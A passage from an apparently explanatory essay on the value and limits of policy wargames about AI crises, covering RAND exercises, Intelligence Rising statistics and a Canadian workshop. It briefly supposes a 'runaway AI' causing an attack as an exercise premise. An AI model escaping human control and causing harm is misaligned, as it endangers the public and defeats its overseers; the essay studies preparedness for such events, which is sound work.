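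Roles in rival governments are harder to cast well. A former American official can draw on experience when playing the Secretary of State, but an American playing China's president may mostly act out American beliefs about China.

Facilitators also influence the outcome. RAND's players receive courses of action from their imaginary staff, and an option on that list is much easier to choose than one they have to invent. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs to sharpen the discussion. These changes probably made the later sessions more useful, but the four runs were not exact repeats as a result.

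Players in these exercises don't face the real consequences of their decisions. They can cooperate without voters calling them weak, or risk a nuclear war without endangering anyone. It isn't obvious whether this makes them more cooperative or more reckless than real leaders, so an analyst can't simply correct for it.

Suppose that players had reached an agreement in 30 of the 43 Intelligence Rising games, or 70%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points. This would be a fairly good estimate of how often similar players agree under similar rules, but it would not mean that the United States and China have a 70% chance of agreeing. A thousand more games would shrink the standard error but still would not show how likely the two countries are to agree.

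Games provide better evidence about what a government lacks. In every Robot Insurgency run, the players needed to know who was behind the attack and had no quick way to find out. The value of that finding doesn't depend on how likely the attack is or on whether the players resemble the real cabinet, since almost any advisers would need the same information. The players also discovered that some sensible responses ruled each other out, which an official might miss when reading about each one separately. Girven says RAND's series aims at preparedness rather than prediction.

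Practice may be useful in itself. An official who has spent two hours in an exercise wondering whether a rival or a runaway AI caused an attack might be slower to blame the rival in a real crisis. Testing this would require comparing officials who took part with similar officials who didn't, ideally in a new exercise some months later.

None of these exercises is known to have changed a government's decision. The Canadian workshop was well placed to do so because of its co-host, but its published results are recommendations. Some participants in Ottawa called for ways to share information between competing powers, but many other people had proposed something similar. Trump and Xi's agreement in September 2026 on a channel for reporting AI incidents therefore doesn't show that the workshop had any influence.

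Leaders can also ignore a game that turns out to be right. In September 1964 an American war game called Sigma II suggested that bombing North Vietnam would not make it give in. The United States began a sustained bombing campaign six months later.
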